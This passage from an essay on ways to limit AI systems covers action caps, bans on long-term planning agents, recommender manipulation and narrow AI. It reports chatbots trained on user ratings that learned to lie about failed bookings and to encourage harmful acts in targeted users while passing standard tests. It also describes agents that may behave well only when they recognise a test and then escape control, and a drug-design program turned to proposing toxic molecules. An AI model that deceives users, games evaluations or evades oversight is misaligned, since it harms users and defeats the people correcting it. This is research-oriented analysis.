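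Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk, but argues that a higher limit lets an agent bring about more outcomes, including more dangerous ones, so usefulness and risk often rise together. This is a reasonable argument for having a limit, but a regulator would need something else to decide where to set it.

### Large actions and many agents

An agent that sends 10,000 emails one at a time takes 10,000 actions, but if it writes a program to send them and then runs it, it takes only two. Osogami would let regulators count only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software or dealings with people, and leave out the agent's internal reasoning. This is sensible, since reasoning alone changes nothing outside the computer, but it puts no limit on how long the agent can plan between counted actions.

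His proposal addresses bundling by requiring every permitted action to be safe by itself in normal conditions. If an agent's action space is too open-ended for anyone to establish this, the proposal treats the agent as unfit for deployment. An agent that can write and run any program has about as open-ended an action space as possible. Taken literally, the rule would keep many coding agents off the market, however few actions they took, unless their developers could show that a sandbox made every program harmless.

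Developers would also write the definitions. Osogami expects them to choose ones that let their agents do useful work, and he sees a benefit in making them list everything an agent may do. But a company with a limit of 40 actions has an obvious reason to define each action broadly, and the regulator would have to detect this.

A company could also split the work among agents, so that 100 agents limited to 40 actions each could take 4,000 in total. To account for this, when one agent passes its results to another, Osogami would combine their actions into a single action graph, which records how each action depends on the others. The regulator would allow a graph of N actions once it had evidence that all graphs of N − 1 actions carry very low risk. A central controller could count the actions, and agents without one would have to report their actions to each other.

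The graph rule closes this loophole but makes the limit much tighter. If 100 agents share a limit of 40 actions, they can't take even one each. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a single security evaluation in July 2026, so a shared limit would have to be in the thousands for such a group to do anything useful.

The count also depends on knowing which agents are working together, and OpenAI had meant to keep those 1,200 agents isolated from one another. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. One company's agent might publish a list of servers with a security flaw, and another company's agent might find the list and use it. Neither company's log would contain the whole sequence.

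### The judgements behind the count

Someone has to decide which actions go on the permitted list. Osogami's clear example of an action that designers can leave out is launching a nuclear weapon. He gives generating a document as an example of an acceptable action, yet he begins with cases in which generated text did harm. Lawyers filed a court document citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and a professor insisted on failing students after ChatGPT falsely claimed to have written their papers. Like BoMAI's answers, a document affects the world through the people who read it, and the count of actions doesn't include what they do next.

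The regulator must also decide which conditions are normal. Opening a sluice gate is routine in most weeks, but during a flood it could put a village under water. Osogami wants a permitted sequence of actions to be safe from any starting state that normally occurs without the agent. He concedes that this may look too cautious, but suggests that the starting state may not matter much in practice. In some random processes, the starting state eventually stops affecting the outcome, just as a pack's original order stops mattering after enough shuffling. He grants that real environments rarely have this property.

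The cap therefore doesn't support the strong claim. It supports the weak claim better, because people need to agree only that extinction and irreversible global catastrophe are bad, which is much easier than deciding how many vases a vial is worth. The remaining difficulty is mostly factual, since nobody knows which actions, in which order, could lead to a catastrophe. But because the cap aims only to prevent such catastrophes, an agent can drain a marsh full of rare birds and stay well within its limit.

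Osogami calls the proposal a baseline and says it does not fully solve the problem. His open questions include which actions to count, how to handle several agents, and how to make sure an agent stops at its limit. He accepts that the rule would slow the growth of agents' autonomy and writes, "This is our intention." He argues that people make mistakes too, but their limited speed and scale often leave time to correct them, while agents can act much faster and on a much larger scale.

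How much the rule would slow them depends on ε. If the limit rises by one action at a time and each rise takes a week of evidence, going from 10 actions to 1,000 takes 19 years. In Osogami's example for training compute, however, a tenfold increase counts as a single small step. By that standard an agent could go from 10 actions to 1,000 in two steps, and the rule would hardly be a limit. Osogami leaves the choice of ε to governments, with guidance from scientists.

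### Banning long-term planners

Osogami's safety evidence comes largely from watching agents behave well, but he warns that an agent may behave harmlessly because it recognises a test, or only until a set date. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen (lead author of the BoMAI papers), Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell think such problems make testing an unsafe basis for regulating the most capable agents. They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and put strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

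Cohen discussed the proposal in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The main example is an agent trained to maximise reward over a long period, which has a reason to make sure nobody can ever withhold that reward.

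To test whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity to escape. If the opportunity is real, the agent may take it, and if it is fake, a capable agent may notice and behave well to pass. *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), a summary of the article, calls such tests "either dangerous or uninformative". Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that tricking agents in tests might work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail with the first agent able to recognize the trick.

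This is a serious problem for Osogami's third filing. A cap still helps somewhat against an agent that is only pretending to be harmless, because the agent gets at most T actions before a person checks. But the regulator has to know whether T well-chosen actions are enough to escape, and can't learn that from a record of good behavior.

Without reliable tests, regulators need another way to recognise the agents they want to ban. Cohen suggested listing the capabilities that would let an agent escape control, then estimating the computing power and type of training needed to produce them. Systems below that level would be legal. He called computing power a crude measure and roughly put the safe level between 10 to the 20-something operations and perhaps 10 to the 30-something. He expected the ban to catch some harmless agents and wanted to relax it as the science improved.

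He would exempt systems that only imitate people, because he thinks even a very good imitator would not pursue radically superhuman plans. At the time, he called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" because they combined imitation of human text, which made them strong, with some weak reinforcement learning. The exemption probably covers fewer systems now. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics.

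The *Science* paper did not consider the systems of 2024 existentially dangerous and said it was very difficult to predict when later ones might be. Less than a year later, *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) said that leading systems were rapidly developing abilities such as deception, persuasion and long-term planning.

Osogami finds the case against such agents compelling but notes that training compute is the only specific test of danger that Cohen and colleagues propose. That test could miss an agent that gains most of its ability while running. The word "designed" in their definition may also exclude some agents, since Krueger and colleagues' learners became far-sighted through selection rather than by design.

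The ban on long-term planners targets incentives and the cap targets effects, so each would allow some agents that the other stops. The ban would allow a short-sighted agent that sends a million messages a day, while a cap of 40 actions would allow a far-sighted agent that needs only 30. BoMAI would be legal under the ban because its objective covers only the current episode, but Cohen admitted that its sealed room would be inconvenient for work that needs frequent contact with the economy.

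### Agents and rules in 2026

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. In January, METR (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 214 minutes. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lower values are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the task lengths might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

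Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take a person, and a 16-hour job might take an agent 100 commands or 5,000, depending partly on how much it puts into each. A regulator also can't judge how safe an agent's attempts are from the fact that it completes a task half the time. But the horizons do give some idea of how often a person would have to step in under a low cap. If a job takes 500 counted actions and the limit is 50, a person has to step in nine times.

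Raising a limit on task length by a fixed multiple could be misleading, because the same multiple could mean a small gain in ability at one length and a large one at another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

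In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Their update for METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

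In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than METR's charts suggest. If he is right, a cap would hinder useful work less than those charts imply, because people already have to step in sooner.

The legal thresholds that Osogami reviews are based on training compute. Besides the EU's, they include the one in President Biden's 2023 order, which made companies report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until President Trump repealed it. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, used the same figure and would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators devised their current approaches assuming that people control the regulated activity. These approaches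 run into difficulty when an agent unexpectedly does something that would break the rules if a person did it.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British regulation, suggests that the government may want to require explicit human approval for certain types of action. This would limit the kinds of action an agent can take on its own, rather than the number. For example, an agent might need approval for its first large bank transfer but be free to run ten thousand web searches. Such a rule could let a human block a dangerous early action that a cap would allow. But an agent could still do great damage through a long series of individually harmless actions, which is what Osogami wants the cap to prevent.

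## A recommender that can only rank items

A content recommender can only choose which articles, videos or posts a user sees, and in what order. It can't spend money, run code or write to anyone, so a rule that requires human approval for risky types of action would never apply to it. A traditional recommender also looks no further ahead than the user's next choice. But what users see changes what they want and believe, and they may act on those changes long after closing the app.

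Restricting a system to ranking items limits its effects, but it can still affect the world through its users, much as BoMAI can through the operator who leaves its room. BoMAI's operator knows that the system is rewarded for his approval, so he has more reason to be on guard than someone scrolling through a news feed.

### Two routes to a click

Suppose a recommender shows a user an article about a proposed tax. She may click because she already cares about taxes, in which case the item leads directly to the click. The article may also change her opinions, making her angrier about taxes so that she clicks on more articles like it next week. A recommender whose objective is total clicks over several weeks therefore has a control incentive over her opinions, since making her angrier increases that total.

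A recommender that counts only the next click seems to have no reason to change a user's opinions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines when this holds. In one example, a recommender can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially values the first conspiracy video at −100, but once converted he values each later one at +100. The loss and the gain cancel out over two steps, and the total is positive from three steps onwards, so a short enough horizon protects Bob.

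A short horizon does harm by encouraging clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses some of the user's trust, which reduces clicks later. A recommender that counts only the next click chooses the headline, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and his co-authors conclude that changing the horizon isn't guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

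### Simulated users whose tastes move

An earlier simulation, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), compared the two kinds of recommender. It represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting them to where their choices were more predictable. Users' preferences changed according to an economic model in which people adopt tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy.

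The long-term recommender drove users far from where they had started and concentrated them in one region. The next-step recommender had the same effect, but a much weaker one. It gained nothing from the later shift, but users still adapted to what they expected to see.

The researchers judged the shifts by scoring the items users chose against the preferences users had at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with a random feed. They also trained a long-term recommender on all three scores together.

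| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the ordinary long-term recommender were the best served when judged by the preferences they ended up with, but the feed had slightly negative value for them when judged by their original preferences.

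The remedy in the last row is close to an impact measure for a single variable, with the initial preferences and the random feed as baselines. It reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. However, Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they noted at the time that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence real recommenders have.

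### Chatbots trained on a thumbs-up

Newer evidence comes from chatbots, which write replies instead of ranking items but can learn from the same kind of immediate feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Another language model played the users, and each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

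In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it higher if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage them.

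The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no different from the untrained model's, so a developer who relied on these tests would have missed the problem.

Safeguards helped less than the team expected. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten steps were not significantly worse than runs with one or two, though Williams and colleagues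 attribute this to unstable training.

A short horizon didn't prevent these failures, because the user's reaction came before the episode ended. But many of the chatbots were catering to users rather than changing them. The therapy user, for example, already wanted the drugs. Influence was clearest in a setting where the user was undecided about something harmful, such as whether to start smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because a user who went ahead would enjoy it and give higher ratings in the next turn. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic.

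A related problem affected real users in 2025. On April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

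Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. A preference for flattery makes this kind of trial misleading, because the model is flattering the people who judge it.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if people come to regret being flattered, as they do with clickbait. But it also gives a model an incentive to change what satisfies them, which was the danger for Bob.

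Experiments with human participants show that flattery can affect people's intentions as well as their ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became less willing to repair it. They also rated the advice more highly, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. That person may not receive an apology as a result, even if they have never used the chatbot.

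Pleasing an audience doesn't always make a model less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a simulated audience's choices to train two small models to write social media posts about news stories. With their more successful method, Qwen3-8B won 57.5% of comparisons with its untrained version, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama-3.1-8B won 52.4% of its comparisons, but its share of posts with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In the sales and election tasks, both models misled people more often after training.

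Not all flattery comes from rewarding flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models after each stage of training. Before training on preferred and rejected answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterward. That training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Evidence from the first stage, when a model only learns to predict text, is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy at that stage and another that did not find it in OpenAI's models.

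These results don't contradict those of Williams and colleagues, whose chatbots kept learning from their users. The models Yang and colleagues tested had learned from fixed sets of answers. But if a model flatters people because it learned from flattering answers, removing its incentive to please won't stop the flattery.

### Scoring with opinions held fixed

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes limiting a recommender's incentive to raise its score by changing people's opinions. Designers change how they score the recommender and leave its actions and time horizon as they were.

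A delicate state is a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Designers specify which states are delicate, then score each action only on effects whose causal paths avoid those states.

Suppose a recommender has to choose between two feeds. Feed A earns 10 clicks on each of two days and doesn't change users' opinions. Feed B earns 8 clicks on the first day and shifts users' opinions towards its own subject, so it earns 15 on the second. Without that shift, it would have earned 8 again.

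| | Day 1 | Day 2, as it happens | Day 2, with opinions held fixed | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Feed B | 8 | 15 | 8 | 23 | 16 |

Ordinary scoring ranks feed B above feed A, 23 to 20. Path-specific scoring ranks feed A above feed B, 20 to 16, because it leaves out the seven clicks that feed B gained by changing people's minds.

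In symbols, let a be the action under consideration and ā a default action, such as showing a random feed. Z stands for the delicate state and S for everything else that affects the reward r. The two scores are

ordinary: Σ r( Sₜ(a), Zₜ(a) )

path-specific: Σ r( Sₜ(a), Zₜ(ā) )

Zₜ(ā) is what users' opinions would be at step t if the recommender had taken the default action. In the path-specific score, S must also develop as if opinions had followed Zₜ(ā). Since Zₜ(ā) doesn't depend on a, the action can't affect the score through opinions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective has no control incentive over the delicate state.

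A recommender that counted only the first day's clicks would also choose feed A, by 10 to 8. But it would ignore every later benefit, including users who come back because the service is good. Path-specific scoring can still count those benefits. In principle, it could also handle flattery within a single reply, if designers could work out how a user would have rated the reply had it not affected her mood.

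That condition is hard to meet because nobody can observe how many clicks feed B would earn on the second day from users it hadn't influenced. Showing them feed B on the first day influences them. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't measure this quantity when effects last more than one step. Designers need a simulation of the users or further assumptions about them.

The designers also have to choose an undisturbed course for opinions. The paper's preferred method is to simulate what would happen under a default recommender that the designers trust. If they can't do that, they can use a rule for how opinions usually develop, or freeze opinions as they are today. This choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose an election is approaching and, without any influence from the feed, users would become interested enough in feed B's subject by the second day to give it 13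 clicks. If the undisturbed course includes this growth in interest, feed B scores 21 and beats feed A, which still scores 20. If the designers freeze opinions on the first day, feed B scores 16 and loses.

### An ice cream and a drifting audience

The paper's first experiment is a small puzzle in which an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can clear it by pushing him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and earns 10. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate, and scores its plans as if he will stay on the path, takes the long route and earns 1.

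The researchers then made the agent move at random one time in ten. If it accidentally knocked the person into the river, it took the shorter route and got the ice cream, which raised its average reward to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues often want this behavior, because the agent adapts to changes it didn't seek. The same behavior is less comforting in a recommender. If a user has drifted into an extremist group, perhaps partly because of earlier recommendations, the system will recommend whatever he now clicks on.

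The other experiment used the toy news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' study, in which selecting the most successful systems had increased the shift in users' interests. Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate but allowed the system to influence loyalty, meaning how often users came back. They selected systems by how well they would have done if users' interests had developed undisturbed.

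Across 100 runs, this slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it increased training time by less than 15%. All three ways of choosing the undisturbed course worked about equally well, though the simulated default recommender did slightly better. Loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, swapping systems between audiences, reduced the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommendations more accurate.

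The drift never stopped, however, even though the system no longer gained from it. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Accurate recommendations changed them more, because an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics.

The two-day example can show the same thing. Suppose a feed C would earn 12 clicks a day from users with undisturbed opinions, because it shows the stories that interest them most. Those stories also happen to make users' views more extreme. Feed C's path-specific score is 24, so the recommender picks it over feed A. A penalty on opinion change, like the one Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022, would have counted against feed C.

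Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves when many influences pull in different directions.

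This is a guess, and they say that proving stability is an open challenge. The study of personal conflicts is a reason for doubt, because flattering advice changed what people planned to do about a quarrel, and presumably would have done so whether the model flattered them to earn a reward or by default.

### Who decides that opinions are delicate?

The objection that boundaries encode values applies to this method too, because somebody has to decide what is delicate and what course it would take if undisturbed. Farquhar and colleagues accept the objection for the first decision, calling the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision.

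They make such a decision in their own experiment, where they assume that a recommender shouldn't try to change users' interests but may try to bring them back more often. A parent worried about compulsive scrolling might want the reverse. The proof works for either choice, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

The undisturbed course isn't neutral either. Carroll and colleagues (2022) and Farquhar and colleagues both used a random feed to represent it. Carroll's team ideally wanted to know how people's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and had full control over the process, and used the random feed as a practical substitute. But if most of a site's videos are celebrity gossip, a random feed will be mostly celebrity gossip too, and few people would call the resulting tastes natural.

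Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that people welcome some changes to their preferences. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recipe app that scores its suggestions by his present tastes isn't rewarded for helping him like them. They argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that a system also needs to learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences.

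The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues supports them with a more general argument. The numbers that describe Bob's conversion could also describe a beginner who hates his first piano lesson and loves the later ones. Most people would object to the first kind of influence and many would welcome the second, even though the causal diagram and the rewards are identical. The formal model therefore can't always determine whether an influence is acceptable, and a person has to make that judgment. This refutes the strong claim, at least for systems that influence people.

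The same paper compares eight ways of scoring an AI whose actions change people's preferences, including a group that covers path-specific objectives, and finds faults in all of them. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life and, left alone, would never pursue it. An assistant scored by the preferences he would have without its influence has a reason to push him into it, and the score counts the result as a success even though Derek is miserable. A stricter method forbids any influence on preferences, so the only behavior it accepts is usually doing nothing, which is safe but not useful in terms of Shah's three-way conflict.

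The reply to the objection is that it is much easier to say what a system must not manipulate than to say how to value it. Farquhar and colleagues ask readers to imagine having to specify which user preferences are desirable. A socialist and a conservative could never agree on a reward for political opinions, but they might well agree that a news feed shouldn't be rewarded for changing anyone's. Designers only have to decide whether a state is delicate, whereas a reward would require them to rank every opinion a user might hold. Sometimes the law has already settled the question, as with trading systems, whose designers don't need a theory of the right share price to know that deliberately moving the price may be illegal.

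For a news feed, this reply is enough to support the weak claim about incentives. Designers can remove a recommender's incentive to manipulate political opinions without deciding which opinions are good. An impact measure would also need a weight for each kind of change.

The reply is weaker than it looks because designers can't play safe by putting every state on the list. A clickbait feed might earn 12 clicks on the first day but only 4 on the second, because users have stopped trusting it. It scores 16 and loses to feed A. If the designers decide that trust is delicate too, they must score the second day as if users still trusted the feed. Clickbait then scores 24 and wins. Holding a state fixed removes both the reward for manipulating it and the penalty for damaging it, so designers have to decide, for each state, whether they are more worried about manipulation or neglect.

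Stability also requires some of the judgement that the list avoided. To find out whether accidental drift is harmless, someone has to look at how users changed and decide which changes were bad. As with a deadline, they only need to recognise serious harm, which people can do after a trial. But a company that measures only clicks and ratings won't notice the harm, and users in OpenAI's trial liked the update that the company had to withdraw.

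Asking users which changes they want would move some of these decisions to the people they affect. For example, a site could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) calls this idea promising but says it wouldn't entirely avoid value judgements, because the site has a conflict of interest and some users' wishes may be unethical to follow. Ashton and Franklin add that a recommender could try to change these wishes, or meta-preferences. Meta-preferences would then be another delicate state, and someone would have to define how they would develop undisturbed.

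The reply fails for systems whose purpose is to change people. A maths tutor should change what its pupils believe about fractions, and a therapy chatbot should change how its users feel. If designers treat those beliefs and feelings as delicate, the system has no incentive to do its job. If they don't, someone has to decide which changes count as progress.

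## Models confined to one subject

A program that designs drug molecules covers one subject and has no audience to flatter. It only proposes chemicals, and people do the rest. In 2022, after an international security conference prompted them to think about misuse, Urbina and his colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals published a test of how much harm such a program could help someone do.

The company's software, MegaSyn, normally uses toxicity data to avoid drugs with dangerous side effects. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the team reversed this to search for toxic molecules and left the software running overnight. In less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, it generated 40,000 substances, including known chemical weapons and many new candidates that might be toxic. Urbina said the process was no different from the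 company's normal work.

MegaSyn stayed within one subject, which determined what it was good at but did not limit how much damage its output could do. A chess program is just as narrow, but its worst possible output is a bad move. The designers could not have made MegaSyn safe by leaving out toxicity predictions, because it needed them to avoid poisonous molecules. Anyone who controls the scoring can use the same predictions to look for poisons.

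An incentive limit wouldn't have helped either, because the harmful aim would come from a person and the software would have no aims of its own. BoMAI's operator, by contrast, might release a destructive fungus by accident. The list harms nobody until someone makes one of the substances, so the remaining protection is whatever outside the software stops people from making them.

### Narrow tasks and broad knowledge

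Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can get the benefits of very advanced AI from a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task, without building a single all-purpose agent. One of the services would be developing new services.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translator turns one text into another and then stops, so the task is narrow. But a translator that understood psychology, history, chemistry and engineering would do the job better. He therefore limits the task but lets the system's knowledge be as broad as is useful. The training examples and the scoring define the task implicitly, so nobody has to define translation formally.

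Drexler expects efficiency to keep a translation system on its task. If developers select for both quality and low cost, any computation spent on something other than translating counts against the system. This limit relies on incentives, and it works only if the score measures translation quality rather than customer satisfaction. Scoring satisfaction was the problem with chatbots trained on users' ratings. Drexler warns of a similar danger, that advanced services could please the people they harm.

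Drexler also addresses the usual worry that an agent told to cure cancer might steal resources, fill the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. He answers that it makes no sense to treat cancer research as one task, because it consists of many different jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and allocating money, which separate systems could do. Physicians, patients, regulators and legislatures already oversee this work, often because the law requires it. He concludes that designers can automate biomedical research without first defining human welfare.

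This is a good answer to the kidnapping agent, since a system that only models cells has no use for kidnapped patients. It still requires value judgements, which it leaves to the people who already make them, one proposal at a time. Drexler also suggests building models that predict what people would approve of. He connects these to Armstrong's work on low-impact AI because they would contain information about which side effects people consider significant. His services therefore support the weak claim and may also need something close to an impact measure.

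*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions. One objection in the debate that followed was that the more powerful a service is, the harder it is to ensure that it is safe by itself. MegaSyn illustrates this problem, although it is not superintelligent. Drexler accepts that services are neutral and could help people do harm, but he hopes that other services would help detect and stop those people. He also grants that services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build.

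Critics later objected that specialised models cost more than a general model when there are many tasks. Suppose that training a specialised model from scratch costs £20 million, while a general model costs £500 million plus £1 million to adapt it to each task. Specialised models would be cheaper for ten tasks, at £200 million against £510 million, but for a hundred tasks they would cost £2 billion against £600 million. Developers have mostly adapted a few large general models to many jobs.

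Defenders of the services model reply that a general model can still fill a narrow role, and that its generality makes it easier to specialise. The role can be narrow, but a customer-service assistant built on a general model may still contain a great deal of information about poisons. A fault in the general model may also appear in every assistant a company builds from it. Large language models have also made general agents look easier to build than the 2019 report assumed.

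### A zone between useless and dangerous

A newer proposal limits the system's abilities as well as its task. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 essay by Mateusz for the organisation Convergence Analysis, starts from the pessimistic assumption that nobody will slow AI down much or learn in time how to make an arbitrarily powerful system safe. The remaining option might then be a system that is very strong at some things and deliberately weak at others.

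Imagine giving every system a score for each of its abilities, so that its profile is a list of numbers

c = (c₁, c₂, … , cₙ)

Some capability profiles are strong enough to deliver much of what people hope to get from superintelligence. Some are dangerous because their abilities combine to give the system power that people can't limit or interrupt. Mateusz conjectures that some profiles are useful without being dangerous, and calls this range the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities". A system in this zone might be brilliant at designing medicines but bad at persuading people and unable to copy itself to another computer.

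The essay lists the zone's existence, size and stability among the open questions. Its best example is AlphaFold. Mateusz argues that this program removes some bottlenecks in biological research and won't cause an existential catastrophe "on its own". That qualifier matters because MegaSyn wouldn't cause a catastrophe on its own either.

Mateusz puts subjects like MegaSyn's in a category he calls high-risk domains, where the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. He says such domains are common, and his examples include self-driving cars, psychotherapy and medical research. For these he wants limits on what the system can do inside its domain, stricter limits on what it can do outside, and a way to interrupt it in both cases.

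MegaSyn would have trouble meeting each of these requirements. Nothing limited which molecules it proposed within its domain, and its effects outside that domain depended on who read its list of molecules. People could interrupt the program, but anyone who had already copied the list would still have it.

The essay's evidence that a model can have some abilities without others is mixed. Mateusz notes that OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly, and that OpenAI's Deep Research failed to add four-digit numbers. These examples date from early 2025, and he says it isn't clear how long such gaps will last. The gaps also appeared by accident, whereas a safety case needs gaps that designers can choose and that remain when the model improves.

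People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that intelligence has a common core that might be hard to divide. But dyslexia and dyscalculia each impair one ability and leave general intelligence intact. If AI resembles people in this respect, designers might be able to make a generally capable system with a particular weakness. The human comparison gives less support to the opposite design, a system that is expert in one subject and weak at everything else.

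Mateusz also considers the objections to Tool AI, an older idea for a system that, like an oracle, only gives answers and advice. Companies would be tempted to abandon it, because a system that acts for itself is often more useful. They could also stretch a vague definition of "tool" to cover nearly anything. And an intelligent tool might find that acting like an agent helped it achieve the goals people gave it. He replies that a bounded system can act for itself as long as it stays within a narrow domain, so companies would give up less by using one.

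Confining a system to one subject reduces its incentive to cheat but doesn't fix the vague definition, since "medical research" is no easier to define than "tool". It answers the last objection only if the system is too weak outside that subject to get around its limits. Mateusz accepts this condition and says that designers have to match their safeguards to the system's weaknesses.

One reader doubted that a safe alternative would stop anyone from building more powerful systems. The reader argued that even if the leading companies agreed to hold back, many others would soon be able to build dangerous systems, and that a world reasonable enough to hold back wouldn't already be rushing ahead. Mateusz answered that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on what kind of AI is already available, though he didn't claim that changing this view would be easy. The reader also thought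 the ideal AI would reason very well in a narrow domain and badly about matters such as taking over the world, but that such an AI seemed hard to build on current understanding.

### When a narrow skill needs broad training

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested part of this worry on a very simple problem. They observed that the best systems in any one field are now general systems that are fairly good at everything, and asked whether the best systems have to be general.

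Their networks received a row of 64 zeros and ones, along with four switches. Each switch stood for an easy task, saying whether four particular positions in the row held an odd or even number of ones. With all four switches on, the network had to give the answer for all sixteen positions together. If the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 1 ones, the separate answers are odd, even, odd and odd, and the combined answer is odd because there are seven ones in total.

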